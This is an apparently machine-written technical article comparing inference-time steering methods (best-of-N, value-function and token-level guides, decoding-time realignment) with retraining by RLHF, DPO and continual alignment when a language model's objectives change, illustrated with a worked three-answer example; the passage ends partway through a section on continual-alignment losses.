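# Inference-Time Alignment or Retraining: How to Update a Language Model When Its Objectives Change

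## Changing the objective of a trained model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its developer first trains it on a large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and answer in ways that people prefer. This further training, which researchers call alignment, needs an objective, which is a description, in numbers or in words, of what makes an answer good.

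Objectives change after a model has gone into use. OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec, which it revised four times between September 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A fifth revision, on October 29, 2026, regrouped the guidance around five values and dropped most of the detailed advice on style, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such notices. However, the standard training pipeline assumes a single pass over a fixed set of preferences, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual training. New regulations, shifting norms and newly discovered failures all require corrections that a single pass cannot make.

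A developer with a new objective can act in two places. It can alter the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets; this is retraining. Or it can leave the weights alone and intervene while the model writes each answer, for instance by choosing among several drafts or by adding instructions to the prompt. Researchers call this inference-time alignment, or steering. The model from which either kind of update starts is the base model. (Some writers keep that term for the raw product of the first stage of training. Here it usually means a model that already follows instructions.)

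### How a score comes to stand for what people want

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*). An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. For any prompt x, the base model defines a probability distribution over answers y, written p(y|x). Changing the model's behaviour means moving probability from some answers to others.

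To decide which answers should gain, developers usually collect comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains how these choices become scores. The developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number r(x,y), and assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

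P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other is preferred with probability 73%, and one that scores two points higher with probability 88%. Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the model ranks it correctly by one point, and 1.31 if the model ranks it wrongly by one point.

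A single reward score is a rough measure of human preferences. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, object that a single score cannot represent every set of preferences. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores for the three can reproduce those preferences. The objection is sound, but it doesn't favor either retraining or inference-time steering, since researchers have built versions of both that don't use a single score.

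Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in a three-step process. The standard example is the 2022 recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT. According to Lambert, the developer first trains a model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. It then fits a reward model to comparisons, for which OpenAI used 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the model generates answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, optimises the same objective directly from the comparisons.

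### The objective that retraining and steering share

The training objective must include more than expected reward, because a model that maximised only that would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent, with examples they cite from translation, summarisation and dialogue.

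The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. KL divergence measures the movement. For a candidate model q and a base model p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all answers. It is the average, over the answers that q gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable q makes them than p did. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. The objective is then

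J(q) = (expected reward under q) − (1/β) · KL(q‖p).

The strength β sets how much movement a point of reward justifies. (Lambert and many others write β for the coefficient of the penalty itself, so that their β is the reciprocal of this one.)

The best q has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Multiply the objective by β, which does not affect which q comes out best, and write both terms as one sum:

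β·J(q) = Σ q(y|x) · [ β·r(x,y) − log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution t by reweighting the base model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward:

t(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ p(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y))

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the definition gives β·r = log t − log p + log Z, and putting this into the sum leaves

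β·J(q) = log Z(x) − KL(q‖t).

Z(x) does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals t. The tilted distribution t is therefore the unique optimum. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, note that information theorists had the same result by the 1960s and 1970s. They also describe the distribution's extremes. At β = 0 it is the base model, and as β grows without limit it concentrates on the highest-scoring answer the base model can give.

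### Three answers and two rewards

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and β = 1. The old reward gives them 0, 1 and 2 points. The new reward swaps the scores of B and C.

| Answer | Base probability | Old reward | Tilted by old reward | New reward | Tilted by new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.09 |

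For the old reward, multiplying the base probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39 gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. B overtakes A as the most probable answer. C has the highest score but remains less probable than B because the base model gave B three times as much probability. A model that always answered C would score 2, but its divergence from the base model would be 2.30 nats, for a net value of −0.30. The tilted distribution has a net value of 0.77, and the base model 0.50.

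With the new reward, the same base model yields a very different target. B rises to 0.72 and C falls below its starting value. The second tilt also moves the model farther than the first at the same β, 0.40 nats compared with 0.30. A developer can instead fix the distance, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar do by limiting the KL divergence, and β is then the value at which the divergence reaches that limit. The choice between fixing β and fixing the distance matters when a new reward model spreads its scores more widely than the old one, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

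The starting point of the second update also matters. Suppose the developer had retrained the model all the way to the old target, discarded the original and then tilted the retrained model by the new reward. The result would be 0.07, 0.70 and 0.23. C keeps more than twice the share it should have, because tilting twice is equivalent to tilting the original once by the sum of both rewards. To remove the old objective's influence, the developer has to go back to the original model or cancel the old reward explicitly.

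### Two ways to approximate the same target

Z(x) is easy to add up by hand for three answers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Z(x) sums over all of them, each with its own reward, which is why Wang and colleagues call the calculation infeasible.

Generating the answer one token at a time does not avoid the problem. Under the tilted distribution, the correct probability of the next token is the base model's probability times a correction factor. This factor is the average of exp(β·r) over all possible continuations after that token, divided by the same average taken just before it. Both averages still cover an enormous number of continuations. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) study models that act over many steps and consider exact sampling intractable in that setting, even with access to the weights.

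When the reward has a known ceiling, an exact procedure is to draw answers from the base model, keeping each with probability exp(β·(r − ceiling)), until one is kept. In the three-answer example with the old reward, this takes 3.4 draws on average. But the number of draws grows exponentially with the gap between the rewards of ordinary answers and the ceiling. At β = 1, a gap of 20 points can mean hundreds of millions of draws for one answer.

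Practical methods therefore approximate t. One approach follows from the last line of the derivation, which shows that raising J(q) is the same as shrinking the divergence between q and t. RLHF searches the distributions that the model's weights can express for one close to t, which Korbak and colleagues identify as variational inference. The alternative, also standard in statistics, is to keep p unchanged and process its samples so that they resemble draws from t. Many steering methods do this, including best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, and guided decoding, which adjusts the probabilities of each next token.

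The correspondence is limited because real training runs stop short of t, and because a written instruction in the prompt has no reward or β. The instruction changes x, and the developer relies on earlier training to have taught the base model to respond to it properly.

Korbak and colleagues think the greatest benefit of this view is that it separates choosing a target from approximating it, which seems right. An update can fail because the target t is wrong or because the method doesn't approximate t closely enough, and a better method helps only with the second problem. If the reward is badly wrong, a closer approximation may well do more harm, a problem known as over-optimisation.

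### Four kinds of change

"The objective has changed" can describe quite different events.

Sometimes a developer keeps the same goals and changes only the balance between them. Suppose one model scores how helpful an answer is, another scores how unsafe it is, and the objective is the first score minus λ times the second. A developer that wants more caution can raise λ without collecting new comparisons or training a new reward model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes a method for setting λ from a safety constraint instead of tuning it by hand, and then passes the combined score to whichever steering procedure the developer prefers.

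Replacing the reward model is a bigger change because it alters how answers are ranked, as with B and C above. A developer does this after gathering new comparisons or finding a problem with the old reward model. The developer must collect the data and train the new reward model before either steering or retraining, so this work does not favour either method.

A new written rule can occasionally be reduced to a yes-or-no test. For a rule such as "never use a curse word", Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that gives every forbidden answer probability zero and keeps the others in their original proportions. In the example, forbidding answer B leaves A at 0.86 and C at 0.14. Most rules can't be reduced this way. The principles for users under 18 that OpenAI added in December 2025 include "meet teens where they are", which no simple filter can test for. Someone has to turn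 such a rule into graded examples, or give it to the model and see how it responds. This takes time. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes writing its rules up to three months ahead of what its models do, and gives lagging training as one reason the models do not fully match the text.

Correcting a fault does not change a model's objective. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. The model's behavior had changed in a way OpenAI did not want, while its standards for content had stayed the same. In such cases, acting quickly and finding the cause both matter a great deal. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the time that one of its models spent thinking under the "Extended" setting, and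 it fixed the problem by restoring the setting.

These four kinds overlap in practice, since faults often prompt new rules. Chen and colleagues add a distinction that applies to all four. In alignment forgetting, a model loses a behaviour it used to have. In alignment conflict, two norms in force at the same time are incompatible. They find that most existing methods for continual alignment address only forgetting. When norms conflict, the developer has to decide which one takes priority, since neither retraining nor steering settles that choice.

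### What the choice turns on

For many organisations, access to the model's weights determines the choice. Hwang and colleagues observe that the most capable commercial models are mostly available only through an interface that hides the weights. Customers of these models can only steer them, unless the vendor sells retraining as a service. Developers that hold the weights use both steering and retraining. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to recognise signs of distress more accurately, and in January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

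For developers, the choice between steering and retraining depends a good deal on how many answers the model will give before its objective changes again. Wang and colleagues recommend steering partly because it permits "continual adaptation" as goals evolve, and a new λ or a new scorer can take effect with the next answer. But steering by sampling takes extra compute for every answer, while retraining takes most of its compute at the start.

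Sampling methods also depend on coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to the answers the new objective favours. According to *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), these methods are limited by the base model's ability to produce good candidates. An answer with a base probability of one in a million will almost never appear among 100 drafts, however highly the reward model would have scored it. Reinforcement learning also starts from the base model's own samples, but each update changes what the model samples next. This may let retraining reach answers that steering cannot, but it may also unintentionally weaken the model's other abilities or its adherence to earlier objectives.

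Three questions remain. Do errors in the reward model harm inference-time alignment or retraining more? Does a rule in the prompt hold up as well as a trained-in rule when a user tries to break it? If a developer first steers the model at inference time, while the objective is still changing, how much of the resulting behavior can the developer later train into the weights?

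## The case for steering a model with fixed weights

The main complaint against retraining is that it is rigid. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, grant that a model with updated weights is efficient to run, but object that it offers "little configurability on the reward". Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, say retraining produces a static model with a fixed alignment strategy. A developer that changes its objectives has to train again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* points out that this may be necessary for every application, user group or change in safety requirements.

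*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that a good method should have. It should raise the reward without damaging the model's other abilities, and it should take little compute to run. It should let users adjust its strength, and let them add new rewards during use without changing the model. It should also work on models that outsiders can reach only through an API. According to the paper, reinforcement learning takes little compute to run but lacks the last three properties, while best-of-N lacks only compute efficiency.

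For people outside the large laboratories, the argument is partly about money and partly about access. In the talk *Alignment on the Fly*, Huang describes wanting a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) but being able to afford to train only a 7-billion-parameter one. Hosseini and colleagues list GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as models whose weights outsiders cannot access.

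Steering is also easy to undo, since setting β to zero restores the base model exactly. A developer that retrains can go back too, by keeping the old weights. The larger advantage of steering is that the setting can differ for each request. A single steered model can apply a heavy penalty on unsafe content for one customer and a light one for the next, while a developer that relied on retraining would need a separate model for each.

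All of this sounds as if nothing ever has to be trained. Whether that is true depends on the method.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N independent drafts, comes closest to the promise. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose N is 4. The old reward scores C highest, so the program returns C whenever at least one draft is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. It returns A only if all four drafts are A, with probability 0.13, and B the remaining 0.53 of the time. Under the new reward, which scores B highest, the probabilities become 0.13 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.11 for C. The developer trains only the new reward model and could even rescore stored drafts.

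Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a new reward model that ranks answers the same way but spreads its scores twice as widely produces the same behaviour. However, N gives only coarse control over the probabilities. With four drafts and the old reward, C's probability is 0.34, as in the tilted distribution, but A's is 0.13 instead of 0.28, and no other N would make both correct.

Soft best-of-N changes the last step. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as follows:

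1. Draw N answers from the base model.
2. Score each one.
3. Pick answer i at random, with probability exp(β·rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(β·r) over all N answers.

Suppose that the drafts are A, A, B and C. With β = 1 and the old reward, C has a 61% chance of being the answer, B 22% and each A 8%. The new reward swaps the chances of B and C. As β grows the procedure turns into ordinary best-of-N, and at β = 0 it picks a draft blindly, which is the same as sampling from the base model. (Wang and colleagues extend the procedure to a weighted pool of several models.)

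With enough drafts, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution t. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of t from the procedure's output is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. By this bound, three drafts are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats at β = 1, but the same guarantee takes about 370 drafts at β = 5 and about 55,000 at β = 10. These are worst-case figures, and many rewards will need fewer drafts. Still, strong steering is much harder to do accurately than mild steering.

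Soft best-of-N also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, and would raise C's chance in the example from 61% to 85%. So a developer who replaces the scorer also has to reset β, which requires some test prompts but no training.

Changing the balance between two existing rewards is similar. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives a method for finding the weight λ on the safety penalty. The developer samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts, scores them for helpfulness and harm, and searches for the λ at which the tilted distribution just meets a chosen limit on average harm. Raising λ never increases the average harm, so a binary search can find this value, which was 0.6 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. If the developer later tightens the limit, it can rerun the search on the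 same scored answers. The result depends on the test prompts resembling the real ones.

The scorer can also compare answers in pairs instead of giving each one a score. Best-of-Nash, a method from Hosseini and colleagues, draws N answers and uses a preference model to estimate, for every pair, how likely people are to prefer one to the other. It then assigns each answer a probability of being chosen, so that no answer in the pool would beat the chosen one more than half the time. This works even when preferences are circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score per answer can represent. If the margins are equal, each of the three answers gets a probability of one third. When preferences change, the developer replaces only the preference model.

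### Scoring unfinished answers

Ordinary best-of-N chooses among finished answers, so it wastes computation completing drafts that go wrong in the first sentence. Blockwise best-of-N chooses as the answer is being written. In the version by Mudgal and colleagues, the program draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there until the answer ends. They reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with K up to ten times smaller than N. The user can also start reading once the first block is chosen.

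Quamar and colleagues draw more samples for the early blocks of an answer than for the later ones. With twelve samples for a four-block answer, a uniform schedule might draw three candidates for each block, while theirs draws six for the first, then three, two and one. They found that their schedule did better than the uniform one on tests of harmlessness, sentiment and arithmetic, while a schedule favouring later blocks did worse. This is probably because the opening of an answer often determines whether the model helps or refuses.

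The finest version works on every token. The program multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the exponential of a score, and then rescales:

new probability of token ∝ p(token) · exp(β · score of the answer so far, including that token)

*ARGS* (2024) takes this score from an ordinary reward model. If that worked well, token-level steering would be as easy to redirect as best-of-N, because it could use any new reward model directly.

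Scoring unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model works badly, because these models learn only from complete answers. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ARGS, which steers this way, on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. A separate reward model graded 100 answers to general requests, and the average grade fell from 1.81 without steering to −9.57 with it. On harmful requests, however, ARGS raised the grade from −6.47 to −3.51. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports a similar pattern: ARGS made a different model's answers less harmful but also less helpful. Both tests used small models, but the explanation doesn't depend on size.

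One remedy is to have the base model complete the answer after each candidate token, then score the completed answer. Huang considers this correct in principle but says that a 500-token answer would take 14 hours. It also may not help. In the test by Hu and colleagues, a method of this kind called Transfer Q* also lowered the grade on general requests, to −2.94. They attribute this to the variance of looking ahead along sampled continuations.

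Another approach uses the reward model's gradients, which indicate how its score would change if one token replaced another. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses them to insert a few "nudging" tokens where the base model's next-token predictions are uncertain. It then generates several versions of the segment that follows and keeps the one with the highest reward. A developer can still redirect the method by swapping the reward model, but must have the new reward model's weights, because an interface that returns only scores doesn't provide the gradients.

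### Training a guide

Most token-level methods now train a second model to score partial answers, so they require a training run even though the served model's weights stay fixed.

One such guide is a value function, which predicts the average reward the base model would get by finishing a partial answer. Mudgal and colleagues train theirs in two ways. In the simpler one, the developer samples complete answers from the base model, scores them, and trains the guide to predict the final score from every prefix of each answer. Many answers begin similarly, so the guide's best prediction for a prefix is the average score of answers that begin that way. The other method, CD-Q, trains the guide so that its prediction for each prefix matches the average of its predictions one token later, and only the last prediction is matched to the actual reward.

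During generation, the program adds β times the predicted value to the log-probability of each candidate token. Han and colleagues reduce computation by predicting values only for the base model's k most probable tokens and giving all the others the average of those values. To reduce it further, Hu and colleagues apply the guide only where the base model is uncertain, which meant steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Even with every token steered, their guide raised Qwen3-1.7B's grade on general requests from 1.81 to 5.53, whereas ARGS had lowered it.

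A value function doesn't supply the average needed for the exact correction to a token. As the previous section explained, that correction uses the average of exp(β·r) over the token's continuations, whereas a value function gives the average of r. Suppose that every continuation of token X scores 1, while the continuations of token Y score 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Both tokens have a value of 1, so the guide leaves their odds unchanged. But the exact factors at β = 1 are 2.72 for X and 4.19 for Y, so the odds of Y relative to X should rise by about half. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that they solve a token-by-token version of the problem, which is more restrictive than the whole-answer version.

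The simpler average is easier to adapt when objectives change, though, because averages are linear. If one guide predicts helpfulness and another predicts harm, the first minus λ times the second is exactly the value function for the combined reward, so a developer can change λ or β without refitting either guide. The exact factor would have to be refitted, because it combines the rewards inside an exponential and depends on β.

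When a new reward model replaces the old one, the developer has to refit the guide. The base model has not changed, so its sampled answers are still good training data, and the developer only needs to score them again before training. The amount of work depends on the guide. Han and colleagues keep theirs separate from the served model and note that the method is most efficient when the guide is much smaller than that model. Hu and colleagues train a guide of the same size as the served model, although they use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

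*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha et al., 2025) trains a small guide directly on comparisons, without a reward model. People, or a program in their place, compare a sampled continuation with the one the base model would produce by always taking its most probable token. Training runs in rounds, and the latest guide helps produce the next batch. The derivation uses the exact factor, but the implementation also substitutes an average. New preferences require new comparisons and another set of rounds.

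Token-level reward models are the other common kind of guide. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a second, usually smaller language model g and define the reward of an answer as the logarithm of the probability that g gives it. That logarithm is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own score. Training uses ordinary comparisons and the same loss as an ordinary reward model, and pushes g to give preferred answers more probability than rejected ones. The decoding rule is then

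new probability of token ∝ p(token) · g(token)^β.

If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.3, while g gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the products at β = 1 are 0.14 and 0.24. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.63. Generating each token takes one pass through each model. Huang, who also co-wrote *GenARM*, puts the time for a 500-token answer at 20 seconds instead of 14 hours.

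Xu and colleagues prove that putting a reward into this form does not restrict what it can express. Subtracting a constant for each prompt turns any reward function into a log-probability, and this changes neither which answers people prefer nor the tilted distribution. But the proof concerns complete answers. Rescaling at every token gives a somewhat different distribution from rescaling once at the end, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes this approximation to token-level guidance in general.

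In GenARM, Xu and colleagues train a separate guide for each objective and give each guide its own exponent, which a user can change between requests. *PARM* (2025) uses a single guide that takes the desired balance between objectives into account. According to *UniARM* (2026), which continues this work, GenARM combines the guides' outputs, while PARM combines sets of parameters inside one guide. Separate guides look more convenient when the list of objectives is growing, since the developer can add one without changing the others.

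Whether this avoids retraining is debatable. The loss for g is the DPO loss without the base model's probabilities, so the developer is still doing something very like alignment training, but on another model. This saves compute because that model can be smaller. Xu and colleagues use a guide with 7 billion parameters to steer a model with 70 billion. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to flow models, which generate by gradual transformation instead of token by token. It openly describes the method as replacing a compute-intensive reinforcement learning run on the strong model with one smaller run on a weak model.

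### Turning an existing alignment up or down

Decoding-time realignment assumes that the developer has already retrained. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, wanted to find the right strength of alignment without training a new model for every candidate β. Let p be the base model and q a model trained to the tilted distribution at strength β. By the rearrangement in the previous section, the logarithm of q/p equals β times the reward minus a constant for each prompt, so the two models between them reveal the reward up to that constant. Multiplying the strength by a factor w gives

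q_w(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · ( q(y|x) / p(y|x) )^w.

For each token, the program runs both the base model and the aligned model, then adds w times the aligned model's log-probabilities to (1 − w) times the base model's. It normalizes the result into probabilities and samples a token. Setting w to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned one. Values above 1 extrapolate to stronger alignment than the aligned model was trained to have. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a request for help making a fake credit card. The model complied at w = 0, advised against the idea at w = 1, and refused at w = 10, though its text was becoming incoherent.

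In the three-answer example, setting w = 2 for the model already aligned to the old reward moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. Training at twice the strength would have aimed for exactly these values. The new reward, however, calls for B at 0.72, and no value of w can raise B above 0.38. Realignment changes only how strongly the model is aligned to an objective it was already trained on. For a different objective, the developer must first train another full-size model. Once the developer has several models, each aligned to its own reward, a version of the same formula can mix them.

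Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. To avoid doing this permanently, Liu and colleagues suggest that the developer use the mixture to find a promising strength, then retrain at that strength alone. Later work has mostly followed this approach. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) lists retraining and distillation as ways to avoid the doubling. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses distillation, training a single model to match the mixture's next-token probabilities. It also offers a way to adjust the strength while the model answers. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies realignment to diffusion models, which generate by removing noise step by step.

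### What a new objective makes the developer replace

The table lists what each method requires when the objective changes. It leaves out rules placed in the prompt, which need no scorer or guide.

| Method | New balance between existing rewards | New reward | What the served model must expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | New weights in the score | New scorer | Finished answers |
| Soft best-of-N | New weights in the score | New scorer, and β reset | Finished answers |
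| Blockwise best-of-N | New weights in the score | New scorer that can judge partial answers | Continuations of a partial answer |
| Value function | New weights, given one guide per reward | Guide refitted to rescored answers | Next-token probabilities |
| Token-level reward model | New exponents, given one guide per reward | New guide trained on comparisons | Next-token probabilities |
| Decoding-time realignment | New mixture, given one aligned model per reward | New full-size aligned model | Next-token probabilities of both models |

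The case for steering is strongest when a developer wants to change the balance between the same goals. In the column for a new balance, the claim of "no retraining" holds for nearly every entry, once the parts exist. A developer that expects to keep adjusting the same two or three goals can prepare a scorer or guide for each and then change the mixture as often as it likes.

Steering methods differ in how much training they need when the reward changes. All of them, like retraining, first need a new scorer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes that theoretical work on steering has mostly taken the reward model as given, and instead examines what kinds of reward a developer can learn from a limited set of comparisons. Once the scorer exists, best-of-N can use it immediately, while a value function needs another training run and realignment needs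 the run that steering was meant to avoid. Best-of-N is therefore the easiest method to redirect, but Han and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for real use. The guides that reduce the computation per answer do so by moving work back into training.

The argument that steering works on models with closed weights is similarly limited. Han and colleagues used their method to teach GPT-3.5 new tool-use skills without access to its weights. But they assume access to the model's output probabilities, which a vendor can also withhold. If a customer receives only text, the remaining options are best-of-N and similar methods, which require paying for every draft.

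Unlike retraining, training a guide leaves the served model unchanged, so the developer can remove a bad guide without lasting damage. Keeping the guide separate also helps when the base model changes. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* notes that alignment trained into a model's weights does not carry over to its successor, so the developer has to repeat the training. A scorer for best-of-N, by contrast, works with any model that writes text. A value function is in theory specific to the model whose answers it was trained on, but Mudgal and colleagues applied theirs to a different base model without further training, and it still improved the answers.

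## The case for retraining

A model steered at inference time needs extra drafts, a guide or a longer prompt for every answer. Supporters of retraining prefer to do the work once. After training, the developer can stop using the reward model and sample one answer per request from an ordinary language model. This can remain true through many updates. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that replaying old data or restricting weight changes adds no delay when the model answers, while giving each new task its own module adds a little.

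Retraining also stores the new behaviour in the weights, so a customer or cloud provider who receives them can run the model without a scorer or a special decoding program. A steered model goes back to its old behaviour if someone runs it without them, which matters most for models that anyone can download.

The third argument for retraining is that best-of-N rarely finds answers that the base model almost never gives, even when the tilted distribution favours them. An answer with a base probability of one in a million would get about half the probability under the tilted distribution if its β·r exceeded that of every other answer by 14, since exp(14) is a little over a million. Reinforcement learning also has to sample an answer before it can learn from it, but small gains can accumulate from one update to the next. A person or a stronger model can also write the missing answer, and training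 on it raises its probability however unlikely it was before.

### One round of RLHF

The usual reinforcement learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One round goes as follows:

1. The current model q writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts (1/β)·log(q/p), a penalty for making the answer more probable than the base model p did.
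3. A further network, the critic, predicts what score to expect. The advantage A is how far the actual result exceeds that prediction.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

To keep step 4 from going too far on one batch, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% earns nothing further until the next batch.

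In the three-answer example, suppose each answer is a single token. The base probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new reward gives them 0, 2 and 1 points. The average score is 0.7, so the advantages are −0.7, 1.3 and 0.3. The first batch pushes B's probability from 0.3 towards 0.36, and reaching the target of 0.72 takes about five such steps. The penalty on B grows along the way. At the target, B's reward minus its penalty is 2 − log(0.72/0.3), or about 1.13, and the same calculation for A and C also gives 1.13. All three advantages are then zero, so training no longer changes the probabilities.

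A PPO run uses four models, according to the *COPR* preprint (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024): the model in training, a frozen copy of the base model, the reward model and the critic. DPO needs only the first two.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO relies on the same relation as decoding-time realignment, the formula for the tilted distribution solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = (1/β) · [ log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) ) + log Z(x) ]

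Any model q is therefore the ideal result of training on some reward. People compare two answers to the same prompt, so when DPO subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, the intractable Z(x) cancels. Putting this gap into the loss for training reward models gives the DPO loss for a winner w and a loser l:

−log σ( (1/β) · [ log( q(w|x) / p(w|x) ) − log( q(l|x) / p(l|x) ) ] ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

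Suppose people prefer B to C, and β = 1. Before training, q equals p, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. At the new target, B's probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.72 and C's has fallen from 0.1 to 0.09. The gap then equals the difference between the two rewards, exactly one point, and the loss is 0.31.

Nothing in the loss stops training at that point, however. If the data contain a comparison only once, with a fixed winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. In the published version of *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) object that this drives the winner's probability towards one and the loser's towards zero, which weakens the pull of the base model. They consider ordinary RLHF more robust because its reward model usually underfits the comparisons. The problem gets worse when a developer trains repeatedly on the same stored comparisons. In their tests, 42%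 of the two-word sequences produced by a model trained this way were distinct, compared with 69% in human text.

### Repeating the process

When preferences change, a developer using DPO collects new comparisons and trains the language model on them. A developer using RLHF must also refit the reward model, which can become less accurate on earlier data. In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward model to comparisons of summaries from one Reddit forum, then continued training it on comparisons from other forums. Its accuracy on the first forum fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. When they used a technique that slows changes to the weights most important for earlier data, accuracy fell only to 72.0%.

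The developer must then choose a starting point. It can pool the old and new data and retrain on everything, which is known as iterated RLHF. This is the safest way to preserve earlier behaviour, but it is expensive and requires keeping all the old data, which privacy rules may forbid. The developer can instead continue training the latest model on the new data alone. This is cheaper, but the model may lose what it learned in earlier rounds.

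Research on continual alignment tries to make the cheaper option perform like the safer one. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that steering complements such methods but can't replace them, because it does not maintain alignment across tasks. This is a weak objection to steering. Continual alignment has to prevent the forgetting that retraining causes, and steering cannot make a model forget anything because it leaves the weights unchanged.

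### Continual alignment as a loss with three parts

Suppose the developer has already trained the model on objectives 1 to t−1, and objective t arrives with new data Dₜ. A general loss for the update is

L(θ) = L_new(θ; Dₜ) + λ·L_keep(θ; θₜ₋₁) + μ·L_replay(θ; M)

Here θ stands for the weights. The first term trains the model on the current preference, using PPO, DPO or a similar method. The second penalises departures from the behaviour of the previous model, θₜ₋₁. The third trains the model again on M, a small store of earlier data. The multipliers λ and μ set how much the old behaviour counts relative to the new. The model learns only from the new data if both are zero, and hardly learns anything new if they are very large.

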